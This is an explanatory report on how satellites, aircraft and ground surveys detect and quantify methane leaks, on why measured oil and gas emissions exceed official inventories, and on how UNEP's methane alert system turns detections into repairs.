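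The wind is hard to estimate because leak sites rarely have an anemometer. In 2025, 15 teams estimated the size of controlled methane releases without being told it. The supplement to the trial's paper, *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, reports that the winds the teams took from weather products agreed only weakly to moderately with those measured on site.

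### How small a leak an instrument can find

An instrument finds a leak if the excess methane in at least one pixel stands out from the noise. He, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated satellite, aircraft, and ground-based observations of a large transient methane release*, use a rule of thumb for the smallest detectable rate. With the noise in grams per square metre, it is:

Q_min = U × W × q × σ

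W is the width of a pixel, σ is the noise, and q is how many times larger than the noise the signal must be, usually 2. For a satellite with 25-metre pixels and 2% noise, or 0.2 grams per square metre, in a wind of 3 metres a second, the smallest detectable rate is 3 × 25 × 2 × 0.2 = 30 grams a second, or 108 kg an hour. *Global satellite survey reveals uncertainty in landfill methane emissions* gives a similar threshold, about 100 kg an hour, for the satellites of the Canadian company GHGSat, which also have 25-metre pixels. In the same wind, a satellite with pixels 5.5 km wide and 1% noise has a limit of about 12 tonnes an hour, because the plume is diluted across a much larger patch of air. A stronger wind also raises the limit, because it thins the plume.

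Engineers therefore have to trade sensitivity against coverage, as the comparison below shows. Most of its figures come from the descriptions of the satellites in the 2025 trial and from Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024), *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*.

| Instrument | Pixel size | Coverage | Revisit time | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
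| TROPOMI (European satellite instrument) | 5.5 × 7 km | Whole globe | Daily | About 10 tonnes an hour |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 m | Most land, in strips 290 km wide | 10 days for each satellite | 1–5 tonnes an hour |
| GHGSat (16 satellites) | 25 m | Chosen scenes about 12 km across | 1–2 days at the test site | 100–200 kg an hour |
| Tanager-1 (Carbon Mapper, a US non-profit) | 30 m | Chosen strips about 20 km wide | About a week at the test site | Misses many leaks below 200–400 kg an hour |
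| MethaneSAT (Environmental Defense Fund) | 100 m or more | Chosen regions | Failed in June 2025 | No blind-test result |
| MethaneAIR (MethaneSAT's airborne forerunner) and other aircraft spectrometers | Metres to tens of metres | The flight path | Only when someone flies | At most a tenth of the satellites' |

The stuck dump valve in the first section released 26 kg an hour. All the satellites in the table would probably miss it, though an aircraft might detect it.

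The probability of detecting a leak rises gradually with its size, so a stated detection limit means little without a probability, a wind speed and a type of terrain. The 2025 trial's organisers, from Stanford and the University of Michigan, looked for this gradual rise in 762 plumes that Tanager-1 had found in the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region in Texas and New Mexico. Smaller leaks should be more common than larger ones, but Tanager-1 found about as many plumes of 200–300 kg an hour as of 300–400, and far fewer of 100–200. It was probably already missing some leaks at 200–400 kg an hour.

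### Tests with known releases

Researchers measure these probabilities by releasing methane themselves. In October and November 2022, Sherwin and colleagues parked two trailers of compressed natural gas in the Arizona desert. As satellites passed overhead, they released the gas through precise flow meters at rates from about 30 kg to 1.5 tonnes an hour. On some passes they released nothing. Six teams of analysts knew where the site was and when the satellites would pass, but not whether any gas was being released.

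The paper counts 134 estimates, but 13 of these were for passes on which the satellite took no image. In the other 121, the teams found 46 of 87 real releases and never reported methane when there was none. Of the 41 misses, 25 came from Sentinel-2 and the US Landsat satellites, which have the highest detection limits of those tested. Teams also reached different results from the same data. Orbio Earth, a German company, found every Sentinel-2 release except one that was far too small for the satellite to detect, while a team from Nanjing University found none.

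When the teams did find a plume, 55% of their estimates were within 50% of the true rate, and the rest ranged up to 4.6 times too high. One company later traced its high estimates to an error in its reference data on how methane absorbs light, which had probably inflated them by a factor of 2.3. Without that company, 63% of the estimates were within 50%. Aircraft did somewhat better in a parallel test, with 68–80% of estimates within that range. The teams were also overconfident: their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 70% of the time. In a second stage, Sherwin and colleagues gave the teams wind readings from the site and let them revise their estimates. A measure of how closely the estimates followed the true rates, where 1 would be perfect, rose from 0.59 to 0.77, so much of the scatter had come from uncertainty about the wind.

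The 2025 trial repeated the exercise over a whole year with twelve satellites. These are some of the results, with the number of real releases each team found and the number of passes without a release on which it claimed to see methane:

| Satellite | Analysts | Releases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanager-1 | Carbon Mapper | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| GHGSat | GHGSat | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
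| EnMAP | UN methane observatory | 29 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Sentinel-2 | UN methane observatory | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |
| Sentinel-2 | Orbio Earth | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |

The two teams in the Sentinel-2 rows made opposite choices near the detection limit. The UN observatory, which sends satellite alerts to governments, almost never reported a plume, but every plume it reported was real. Orbio Earth found three-quarters of the releases but also reported methane in more than half of the blank images, and its estimated rates were unrelated to the true ones. Across all satellites, AI methods falsely reported methane in 19% of blank images, compared with 4% for other methods, though the difference was statistically significant only for Sentinel-2 and Landsat. The purpose-built satellites estimated rates much more accurately. The fitted slope between estimated and true rates, which would be 1 without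 bias, was 0.94 for Carbon Mapper and 0.83 for GHGSat.

Both tests probably overstate how well the instruments work in ordinary use. The desert is bright and uniform, the site had no other equipment to confuse the image, and the analysts knew exactly where to look. A Dutch team in the 2025 trial noted which faint signals it would not have reported with confidence at an unknown site.

To test measurements of the largest leaks, researchers have to wait for somebody else to release the gas. On 8 October 2024, a pipeline operator in New Mexico emptied a section of pipe, and He and colleagues measured the release with nine satellites, an aircraft and a truck. Three of the satellites were weather satellites in fixed positions above the Earth. They took images as often as every seven seconds, so the team could calculate the rate from how fast the plume's mass grew, without knowing the wind. One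 of the two vents peaked at about 500 tonnes an hour. The weather satellites detected 370 ± 30 tonnes in all, compared with the 506 tonnes the operator calculated from the pipe's pressure and volume. He and colleagues think the satellites may have missed the weaker flow towards the end, so they treat the detected mass as a lower bound. The aircraft and truck, which sampled the air directly, underestimated the early rates by about half.

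Errors of this size limit what one image can prove about a company's report. If the company reports a leak of 1 tonne an hour and a satellite team estimates 1.5, the two figures are compatible. If the company reports 50 kg an hour, errors in estimating the wind and the plume's outline can't plausibly explain the gap.

### Which leaks the images miss or exaggerate

A total for a region or a year also depends on which places and times the images cover. Clouds are the most obvious problem, because their water vapour absorbs light at the same wavelengths. Even in the desert, GHGSat lost 42 of 107 passes to cloud in the 2025 trial. Counting cloudy days as days without emissions makes the total too low. Leaving them out avoids that error but biases the sample towards dry regions. The Permian is both dry and high-emitting, so extrapolating from it to cloudier basins such as the Appalachian would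 probably give too high a figure.

Water, snow and dark ground reflect little infrared light, which makes leaks harder to see and estimates too low. They can also produce false plumes, which push estimates up. In one of GHGSat's images from the 2022 test, a pond and a highway near the site gave signals about as strong as a real release of 400 kg an hour. Analysts can often remove such signals by comparing the methane map with an ordinary photograph, or with an image from another day, since features like ponds don't move.

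These instruments need sunlight, so they detect only daytime emissions. Five of GHGSat's satellites pass at around 10 am or 2 pm local time. Maintenance crews also work mostly by day and sometimes vent gas on purpose. The New Mexico operator, for instance, began emptying its pipeline at 11:23 am. If a site vents 2 tonnes an hour for four hours around noon every day and nothing at other times, it releases 8 tonnes a day, but an analyst who multiplies the noon rate by 24 gets 48. This method overestimates emissions wherever venting follows working hours, by an amount that depends on how operators schedule the work.

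Estimates of an intermittent leak can be too low or too high, depending on how many passes the satellite makes and how they are averaged. If a site leaks 1 tonne an hour but only a fifth of the time, its average is 0.2 tonnes an hour. A satellite that passes once will probably find nothing, and the estimate will be too low. If it passes ten times and sees the leak twice, averaging only those two sightings gives a figure five times too high. The correct average includes the eight clear passes that found nothing.

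Surveys miss leaks below their detection limit, which always lowers the measured total. Sherwin and colleagues estimated the share of methane from well sites in the New Mexico Permian that a survey could find if it detected every leak above a given size. The share was 20% with a limit of 1 tonne an hour, 62% with 200 kg and 83% with 30 kg. They describe these figures as upper bounds, and the shares would be much lower in basins with fewer large leaks. Just above the limit, a smaller bias raises the total. Random noise hides some weak plumes and strengthens others, so the ones analysts find tend to look larger than they are.

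The sharpest satellites, such as EnMAP, observe only regions that people select, usually places they already suspect. *Optimizing Methane Detection On Board Satellites* (2025) warns that observing only selected regions severely reduces the number of leaks these satellites might catch. *Global Identification of Solid Waste Methane Super Emitters Using Hyperspectral Satellites* started from cities where TROPOMI had already found high methane, and added the 20 highest-emitting landfills in another data set. This is a sensible way to find large sources, but the average landfill in such a survey emits more than the world average, so applying the survey's average to all landfills would overestimate total emissions. Adding up only the surveyed sites would underestimate the total, because it leaves out the rest.

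### Why an empty image doesn't clear a site

A clear image with no plume is reasonable evidence that the site wasn't leaking above the detection limit at that minute, but poor evidence about the rest of the year. As a rough guide, in the GHGSat results from 2025, about 56% of passes produced a usable image, and GHGSat found 92% of the releases in those images. Suppose a leak of similar size runs a quarter of the time. Each pass then has about a 13% chance of finding it (0.56 × 0.92 × 0.25). If the passes are independent, there is a 25% chance that ten in a row will find nothing.

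If the same leak ran continuously, the chance of missing it ten times would be below one in a thousand. Repeated empty images can therefore rule out a large, steady leak, but they are weak evidence against an occasional one and no evidence against many small ones. Nobody can check most of these results afterwards because, according to the 2025 trial's supplement, confirming a blank image at a working gas site requires measurements on the ground. In a controlled test, the organisers already know whether a blank image is correct.

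An operator who cites images that show no methane plume to support a low emissions report should state the number of passes, how many were clear, the wind speed, and the smallest leak the instrument would probably have detected.

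## Adding up oil and gas methane and comparing it with the official inventory

One image of a leak can't show whether a country's yearly total is right, so researchers survey thousands of sites, add up the leaks they find and estimate the ones they missed. They have done this most thoroughly in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiles the official inventory. Their totals have nearly always been well above EPA's.

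### From a list of plumes to a loss rate

An aerial survey produces a list of plumes with an estimated rate for each. Analysts average each source's rate over all its clear passes, then add an estimate for leaks too small to detect, using a model built from ground measurements or equipment counts. Many also divide the total by the region's gas production to get a loss rate, the share of the produced methane that escapes into the air.

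Suppose an aircraft surveys a region with 10,000 sites (the numbers are invented). It finds 40 large plumes that average 300 kg an hour, each present on half of the passes, and a model puts the average small leak at 0.6 kg an hour for every site:

Large sources: 40 × 300 × 0.5 = 6,000 kg an hour

Small sources: 10,000 × 0.6 = 6,000 kg an hour

If the region produces 400 tonnes of methane an hour, it loses 3% of it. The aircraft detected only half of that loss. If the average small leak were 1.2 kg, the loss rate would be 4.5%, but the aircraft images would be the same.

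Some teams avoid modelling the small leaks by measuring the region as a whole. MethaneAIR, for example, flies about 12 km up and picks out individual plumes above roughly 200 kg an hour. Analysts then use inverse modelling to estimate the region's total methane emissions, and attribute whatever the large plumes don't explain to small or spread-out sources. But this remainder also includes any methane from cattle or landfills that the analysts failed to subtract.

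### How far off the US inventory was

In 2018 Alvarez and colleagues combined earlier research to estimate US methane emissions from oil and gas in 2015. Their total was 13 million tonnes, 60% above EPA's figure, according to the summary in *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*. This equaled 2.3% of the gas produced. Totals built from measurements of individual sites agreed with estimates from the air above whole regions, which is reassuring because the two methods tend to have different errors. EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the gap to 70%.

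Sherwin, who led the blind satellite test in the Arizona desert, also led a much larger study, published in Nature in March 2024. It combined about a million aerial measurements from 15 campaigns with simulations of the leaks that the aircraft couldn't detect. The campaigns covered six regions that together produced 52% of US onshore oil and 29% of the gas. Loss rates ranged from 0.75% in a gas-rich region with very productive wells to 9.63% in a fast-growing region where companies drill mainly for oil. The average was about 3%, roughly three times what the government's inventory implied.

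Williams, Omara and colleagues (2025), in *Small emission sources in aggregate disproportionately account for a large majority*, estimated emissions from 1,901 measurements of wells, compressor stations and processing plants. Most were taken from vehicles carrying instruments that detect leaks as small as 0.1 kg an hour. For each of the 673,940 facilities active in the 48 contiguous states in 2021, their model drew at random whether the facility was leaking and how much, based on the measurements from facilities of the same type. The team added emissions from flares detected by satellite and ran the simulation 500 times to get a range. Their total was 14.6 million tonnes of methane for the year (95% confidence interval 12.7 to 16.8), which is 2.4% of the gas produced and more than double EPA's figure.

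EcoPortal's *Un jet científico sobrevoló 12 cuencas de petróleo y gas* (2026) describes research jet flights over 12 US oil and gas basins, which put the sector's methane emissions at about five times EPA's figure. This is the highest multiple of all the estimates, but it comes from a news report, which deserves less weight than the published studies.

The figures 1.6, 2, 3 and 5 aren't directly comparable, because EPA's estimate has changed and the studies cover different things, so they don't show one gap that keeps growing. Williams and colleagues leave out pipelines, refineries, abandoned wells and leaks in customers' buildings, which other research puts at about 2 million tonnes a year. Even so, their total is on the high side. Seven earlier national estimates average 13.1 million tonnes, and six of them overlap with theirs. The national total is much more certain than its distribution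 across regions. In four basins, including the Appalachian, their results are more than double those from satellites, a difference they attribute partly to sparse satellite data there. They also place 4.3 million tonnes outside any mapped basin, with a range from 1.2 to 6.3.

### A few large leaks or many small ones

Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that roughly 1% of sites account for about half of emissions in most cases. Williams and colleagues instead estimate that 70% of emissions come from facilities releasing less than 100 kg an hour, EPA's threshold for a super-emitter, and that half come from facilities releasing less than 25 kg an hour.

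These results conflict less than they seem to, because one comes from ranking sites and the other from grouping them by emission rate. Emissions are still very uneven in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, where only 0.5% of facilities exceed 100 kg an hour but release 30% of the methane.

The rest of the disagreement comes from two choices about how to treat the data. The first was how often to assume large sources were emitting when aircraft had flown over them only once or twice. Sherwin's team used the observed frequency, so a source that was emitting on its only pass counted as continuous. An earlier study, which supplied most of the measurements, assumed that these sources were as intermittent as the ones with more passes. Sherwin's assumption made the total for large sources 31% higher on average. The second choice was how to estimate leaks below the detection limit. Sherwin's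 team used a model of well-site equipment and, for compressor stations and processing plants, EPA's own emission factors. Their estimate for these leaks was 52% lower than the earlier study's.

Counting a plume seen once as continuous gives the right total if the aircraft flies over every site. Suppose 1,000 sites each leak 100 kg an hour for a quarter of the time, so the true average is 25 tonnes an hour. One flight over all of them catches about 250 sites leaking, which also adds up to about 25 tonnes an hour. The 750 quiet sites count as zero, which already accounts for the time when leaks are off. Cutting the 250 plumes to a quarter of their size would correct for that time twice and give about 6 tonnes an hour.

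Sherwin's treatment of the large sources therefore looks sounder, at least where the flights covered whole regions. Williams and colleagues have the better case on small sources, because EPA's factors are what the measurements are supposed to check. Neither correction would bring the total closer to EPA's.

Other aircraft data also suggest that small sources emit a large share of the methane. Sources below 200 kg an hour accounted for 88% of the methane measured on a MethaneAIR flight over the Uinta Basin in Utah, and 71% on one over the Permian. The simulation gave 92% and 77% for the same areas. This check isn't fully independent, because most of the team worked for MethaneSAT or for the Environmental Defense Fund, which ran it. Surveys with a more sensitive airborne laser, which detects leaks down to about 3 kg an hour, gave similar results in four basins.

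The total is least certain for the smallest wells. Williams and colleagues estimate that US well sites producing less than the equivalent of 15 barrels of oil a day release 4.7 to 6.8 million tonnes of methane a year. The International Energy Agency's yearly methane report, *Global Methane Tracker 2026*, gives 1 to 4 million tonnes for such wells. It cites one study in which 55–60% of the production sites visited had no detectable emissions and the top 10% of sources released about 90% of the methane.

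Williams and colleagues estimate that satellites with a detection limit of 200 kg an hour, if used to check an inventory, would find only about 21% of US oil and gas emissions even if they mapped every site. Sherwin and colleagues put the share at 62% for well sites in the New Mexico Permian.

### Can a few surveys stand for a whole country?

The example of the 1,000 sites partly answers the objection that a few days of flights may not represent a year. Surveying many sites once can replace monitoring a few of them for a long time, as long as the flights take place on ordinary days. Longer records also help. *Declining methane emissions and steady, high leakage rates observed over multiple years* describes a western US basin where emissions fell but the leakage rate stayed high, so the high rate was not a chance result of one campaign.

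The timing problem is more serious for comparisons across years. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* used satellite and surface data to show that US oil and gas emissions varied more from year to year than EPA reported, and that they surged after 2017 as production grew. Because methane released per unit of gas fell steadily over the decade, and Sherwin's measurements span about ten years, their average may overstate the current loss rate.

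**The choice of basins.** Sherwin's six regions produced about half of US onshore oil but less than a third of the gas, and loss rates tend to be high where gas is a by-product of oil. Applying 3% to all US gas would give roughly 18 million tonnes a year, compared with the 14.6 million that Williams and colleagues estimate. Sherwin's team didn't do this, and the Durango Herald reports that they calculated no national average. The two results fit together if the rest of the country loses about 2.2%:

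0.29 × 3% + 0.71 × 2.2% ≈ 2.4%

This is only a rough check because the years and sources covered differ. It suggests that emissions were roughly three times the inventory in the surveyed regions and about twice the inventory for the country as a whole.

Applying these rates abroad is even riskier. *Atmospheric observations suggest methane emissions in north-eastern China growing with natural gas* applied US leakage rates to Chinese gas because few people had measured leakage in China.

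The flights took place in daytime, and Sherwin acknowledged that emissions could be lower at night. Crews do some of their venting during working hours, so the bias is probably real, but it would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap between the measured total and the inventory. If half of the measured total came from large sources that run only eight hours a day and the other half from continuous leaks, the true average would be two-thirds of the daytime rate, and a total measured at three times the inventory would fall to twice the inventory. For the total to match the inventory, every source, including small leaks, would have to stop for 16 hours a day.

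Many wells produce both oil and gas, but a loss rate compares all the leaked methane with gas production alone. For example, two fields might each leak 3 tonnes of methane an hour. If one produces 300 tonnes of methane an hour and no oil, its loss rate is 1%. If the other produces 30 tonnes of methane an hour, plus oil with as much energy as 270 tonnes of methane, its loss rate is 10%, even though both fields leak the same amount per unit of energy. Johnson, Conrad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Methane by the Numbers* that such rates bias comparisons between regions and approach infinity where a field produces almost no gas. This effect partly explains the 9.63% loss rate in Sherwin's oil-focused region.

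This is a good objection to ranking regions by loss rate, but it doesn't affect the comparison in tonnes, because EPA's inventory and the measured totals both cover oil and gas together.

### The global comparison and cases that go the other way

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates methane emissions from energy for every country. Its 2025 estimate was about 80% higher than the total countries had reported to the UN, as quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. The gap was narrowest in Europe, where governments file regularly and some producers use measurements, so part of the gap elsewhere may come from old or missing reports. IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* puts methane emissions from oil and gas at about 81 million tonnes for that year. According to the agency's 2026 tracker, recent studies still find more methane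 in the air than inventories account for.

IEA uses measured data for countries that have them. For places that are hard to observe by satellite, such as cloudy Venezuela and snow-covered parts of Russia, it estimates emissions by applying rates from measured regions to local production. MethaneSAT surveyed basins in 16 countries before it failed, and its results were close to IEA's in the ten countries where it covered more than a quarter of production. Some of that agreement may exist because IEA adjusts its estimates to the available measurements.

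Sometimes the inventory is higher than the outside estimate. China reported about 21 million tonnes of methane from coal to the UN, and a separate estimate based on a register of individual mines gave nearly the same figure, but an analysis of satellite data put it at around 14 million tonnes. A government is unlikely to exaggerate its own emissions by half, so either the emission factors are too high or the satellite analysis misses part of the methane. The IEA treats the difference as unresolved. The IEA also estimates that abandoned oil and gas wells worldwide emit about 3 million tonnes, far above another group's estimate of 0.4 million.

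Measurements can also roughly agree with a count of normally working equipment, as they did for all but the highest-emitting sites in the Barnett.

### A bad method or false reports?

Most of the US gap is in production, where measured emissions are about twice EPA's figure. The gap probably comes mainly from leaks in well-site equipment and accidental releases from storage tanks. Outdated emission factors, and samples too small to include problems such as a stuck valve, also lowered EPA's figure. Petron, a scientist who did not work on Sherwin's study, told the Associated Press (2024) that official accounting has mostly left out the largest leaks.

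Inventories based on production also have a problem with small wells, because a well that produces very little can still leak. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, sites that together produced 10% of US oil and gas released 67–90% of the methane from all well sites.

Companies can underreport methane without lying, because a company that counts its equipment honestly and multiplies by EPA's factors as instructed will report too little. *Colorado's oil and gas industry is vastly underestimating methane emissions* (Oldham) describes an aerial campaign by university researchers and the state health department, which found that companies' inventories were too low by at least a factor of two. The state official in charge concluded that the companies' models need recalibrating and did not accuse them of fraud. The UN Environment Programme says that when companies in its voluntary reporting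 scheme measure more thoroughly, their reported emissions can rise because they find methane they had missed (ABC Color, *ONU*, 2026). Companies that had been hiding known leaks would be unlikely to volunteer for closer measurement.

*Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities* covers an aerial survey of 962 heavy-oil sites in Saskatchewan, Canada, where operators report their own vented volumes. The researchers concluded that operators significantly underreport venting. Because of reporting thresholds, though, a report may follow the rules and still be misleadingly low.

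Rob Jackson, a Stanford climate scientist, told the Associated Press that researchers had shown for more than a decade that the industry emits "far more methane than they or government agencies admit". "Admit" implies that they know the real figure, which regional totals can't show, at least for individual companies. After so many consistent results, though, regulators and companies that keep using the old factors can no longer claim ignorance. Accusing a particular company of a false report would require an emissions figure for its own sites and some sign that it knew better, such as its own measurements or an alert it received and ignored.

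## Turning a satellite detection into a repair

After a satellite finds a large methane leak, someone has to tell the company, and the company has to find the fault and fix it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sends free alerts through its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), but most get no reply.

### From an image to an email

UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory runs MARS with data from 35 satellites. The IEA's guide for governments, written with the observatory's help, describes the process. Analysts use instruments with large pixels to find regions where methane stays high, or single plumes above 10 tonnes an hour. They then look for the source in images with pixels about 30 metres wide. Software scans every new image for possible plumes, and at least two analysts check each possible plume against cloud, smoke, wind direction and earlier images of the site. They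 then match the plume to a facility and a probable operator, using ordinary photographs and databases of oil and gas sites.

The observatory then emails an alert with the coordinates, the time, the estimated rate and pictures of the plume. The IEA says this usually happens one to seven days after detection, while the MARS team allows itself up to 15 days from the date of the image. The alert goes to the country's "focal point", an official or office that the government has nominated. If there isn't one, it goes to the country's permanent representative to UNEP, in the hope that the representative will pass it on. The company gets a copy only if it belongs to UNEP's voluntary reporting scheme, OGMP 2.0, or has asked for alerts. Thirty days later the observatory publishes the data, including whether anyone has replied, and keeps checking the site.

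### Two leaks that stopped

On 22 June 2024 EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, detected a plume over what looked like a gas plant in the Niger Delta. UNEP's *Satellite Data to Methane Action*, a short case study, describes the response. Analysts searched older images and found emissions at the site as early as December 2023, averaging 4.5 tonnes an hour. On 26 and 27 June the observatory alerted the Nigerian government and the plant's operator, Eni, an Italian company that belonged to OGMP 2.0. Eni acknowledged the alert within 12 days. A few weeks later it reported that it had traced the leak to a faulty part of a compressor unit, shut down the compression station and replaced a ring joint. An EMIT image from 22 August showed no plume.

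If the leak ran without a break for six months, it released about 20,000 tonnes of methane (4.5 tonnes × 24 hours × 182 days). The case study shows only three images from before the repair, so the true figure could be much lower. The UNEP press release *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024) describes the leak as fixed in under two weeks. Either that period covers only the repair work, or it refers to Eni's acknowledgement rather than the repair. Soon after the repair, the plant passed to a company outside OGMP 2.0, and the observatory no longer had direct contact with the operator.

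The other leak was at Hassi Messaoud, Algeria's oldest and largest oil field. According to UNEP's *Satellite Data to Methane Action* on Algeria, a plume appeared in every good image of the site since 2013, with signs of one as early as 1999. The source emitted about 27,500 tonnes a year, or 3.1 tonnes an hour. The observatory sent several alerts during 2024, then raised the leak in person with officials and the national oil company, Sonatrach, at events in Algeria that September. The plume was still there on 7 October but was gone on 14 October.

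UNEP's *Technology helping reduce methane emissions, but more action needed* acknowledges that researchers had noticed this leak years before MARS existed. The 2024 alerts alone didn't stop it. The timing suggests that the September meetings led Sonatrach to stop the leak, though the case study doesn't explain what the company did at the site.

### Replies and repairs

| | Alerts sent | Share answered | Leaks confirmed stopped |
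|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 | 1% | Cases in 4 countries |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40 |
| November 2026 | No new figure | No new figure | 46 |

The first row comes from UNEP's 2024 press release, the second from S&P Global's *Global response rate to UNEP methane alerts rises to 12%* (2025), and the third from a UNEP announcement (2026). Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reproduces the text of the November release.

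The jump from 1% to 12% may partly reflect a change in counting. The 2024 figure was 15 replies to 1,200 alerts, but the rate now counts sources over the previous 12 months, according to New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026). A site that has triggered 30 alerts therefore counts as answered after one reply. The MARS team's own count since 2023 is consistent with the newer figures. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in May, reports that the team had received information about just over 170 of more than 1,500 alerted sources, or 11%.

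They had also confirmed repairs at nearly 25 sources, about one in seven of those with a reply. An alert counts as answered when the government or operator investigates and sends information back, even if the gas is still escaping. News reports sometimes confuse answering an alert with fixing the leak. UNEP's goal is for countries to answer 80% of alerts by 2030, but Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) describes it as a push to "investigate and fix" 80% of major leaks.

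A country can meet the goal without fixing anything. Mexico answered all 23 alerts it received in the year to August 2026 but had completed no repairs, according to Irish Examiner's *‘Breakthrough’ as Turkmenistan starts fixing ‘mindboggling’ methane mega-leaks*. One of its unrepaired sources, an offshore facility that emits an estimated 165,000 tonnes a year, was the largest on UNEP's August list. Baker's *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions* reports that satellites have measured 122 plumes there since 2021. Turkmenistan answered only about a fifth of its 192 alerts over the same year, but by then it had stopped eight leaks. UNEP's November release lists Mexico among the countries with newly confirmed repairs but does not identify the source.

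The same release credits governments and operators with "total cuts" in methane equal to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. This figure seems to count gas that had already escaped. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports that the 41 sources stopped by May had released about 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023. The five repairs since June add 125,000 tonnes, which UNEP equates to nearly 2.5 million cars. At that rate, the combined 1.325 million tonnes equals about 26 million cars. The emissions that the repairs prevented depend instead on how long the leaks would otherwise have continued.

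### Who answers

The global response rate averages countries that answer nearly every alert with countries that answer almost none. In 2025 Argentina, Brazil and Mexico answered 100% of their alerts, Turkmenistan 21% and the United States 2%. The US had 350 alerted sources, more than any other country. In the year to August 2026 it answered none of its 138 alerts, and Iran, Russia and China answered none of theirs. Aris (2026), in *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks*, writes that the previous US administration had worked with MARS and that this ended under Donald Trump's second presidency.

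Countries with a focal point for receiving alerts responded to alerts about nearly a third of their sources in 2025, compared with 2% in the 14 alerted countries without one. The IEA concludes that nominating a focal point clearly raises the response rate. Some of the difference must come from willingness to respond, since a government that means to ignore the alerts has little reason to appoint anyone to receive them. The two rates also imply that about two-thirds of the alerted sources were in countries without a focal point. Even if the countries with one had answered every alert, the global response rate would have stayed below 40%.

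By November 2026, 13 countries had reached a rate of 80%. UNEP had counted ten in June and names four that have joined since, so one has probably fallen below 80%. This can happen because the rate covers only the previous 12 months.

In May 2026 the observatory also began publishing a list of the 50 largest sources its satellites had found. Baker counts 17 oil and gas sites on it (11 in Turkmenistan), 22 coal sites (19 in China) and 11 waste sites. The largest was probably a landfill in Chile, which released roughly 100,000 tonnes of methane a year. Until then MARS had sent alerts only for oil and gas, so the operators of about two-thirds of these sources had never received one. UNEP doesn't name the operators, but it publishes coordinates, from which reporters can often work out who owns a site.

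### Why alerts go unanswered

Often the leak has already stopped by the time the email arrives, so there may be nothing to repair. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues report that, judging by the replies, most plumes came from short releases that the operator was allowed to make, either planned or in an emergency.

This explanation relies on self-reports from the minority of operators who replied, and companies with an innocent explanation are probably more likely to reply. In Neuquén, a province of Argentina, inspectors visited a site after a MARS alert and found that it had vented gas without burning it, contrary to the operator's first reports. Outsiders can test some of these accounts by checking how often a plume appears, because each alert includes how many of the good images from the past six months showed emissions. Maintenance is a plausible explanation for a single plume, but not for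 one that appears in nine images out of ten.

Some alerts never reach anyone who could act on them. The observatory infers who operates a site from its location and public data, and the IEA warns that this inference may be wrong. If a company denies that the site is its own, the IEA advises officials to ask neighbouring operators. Many governments can't identify the operator quickly because they have no complete register of who runs which facility. Even governments that identify the operator may have no power to make it respond. CATF, an environmental group, notes in *Methane Abatement in Algeria's Oil and Gas Sector* (2026) that Algeria has no rule requiring companies to look for leaks and repair them, so what they do is largely up to them.

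Operators may also lack money or parts. After a MARS alert, Yemen's national oil and gas company found several leaking valves, repaired some with what it had, and began seeking funds for the rest. A Canadian operator fixed a failed valve in one week, but Baker reports that repairs often take one to eight months and sometimes over a year. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues don't count temporary fixes or unfinished projects as repairs, so their count understates how much work is under way. Some leaks persist for reasons other than cost. CATF estimates that searching Algeria's oil and gas production sites for leaks every three months would save about $15 per tonne of methane avoided, because the companies could sell the gas. Turkmenistan ignored its leaks for years because it had so much gas that the losses hardly mattered. People in its capital say it changed course after newspapers exposed the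 leaks in 2023.

### The IEA's proposed deadlines

The IEA and the observatory have proposed a procedure for governments that want to answer. An official first sorts each alert by urgency. A leak above 5 tonnes an hour, which puts it in the top quarter of all MARS detections, goes straight to the urgent track. Smaller leaks are ranked by their rate and by whether satellites have seen plumes there before. These are the proposed time limits in days:

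| Step | Urgent | Fast | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign an official and classify the alert | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Notify the operator | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Operator finds the source, repairs it or plans a repair, and files a form | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Official checks the form and inspects the site if necessary | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Record the event and report back to UNEP | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 90 |

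The operator first checks its own maintenance logs and visits the site if they don't explain the plume. If it finds no leak, it still has to describe how it searched, because the leak may have stopped before the visit. The IEA tells officials that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong". The observatory had no false alarms in the 2025 blind test, which supports this.

The IEA itself calls the deadlines ambitious. Eni took 12 days to acknowledge the Nigerian alert and a few more weeks to explain the leak, so in one of UNEP's best examples the operator would have missed its deadline on both the urgent and the fast track. A government that misses a deadline faces no consequences, because the procedure is voluntary unless a country writes it into its own law.

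The IEA also suggests that governments keep the operators' forms confidential, so that companies are less reluctant to file them. Confidentiality would probably bring in more replies, but outsiders could not compare what a company told the government about a leak with what it put in its yearly emissions report.

### Alerts with legal force

The Neuquén inspectors could act on what they found because companies there need a permit to vent gas. They gave the operator two days to show a permit and ten days to stop venting unburned gas and install a new ignition system. Within a few weeks of the alert, satellite images showed a lit flare and no methane plume.

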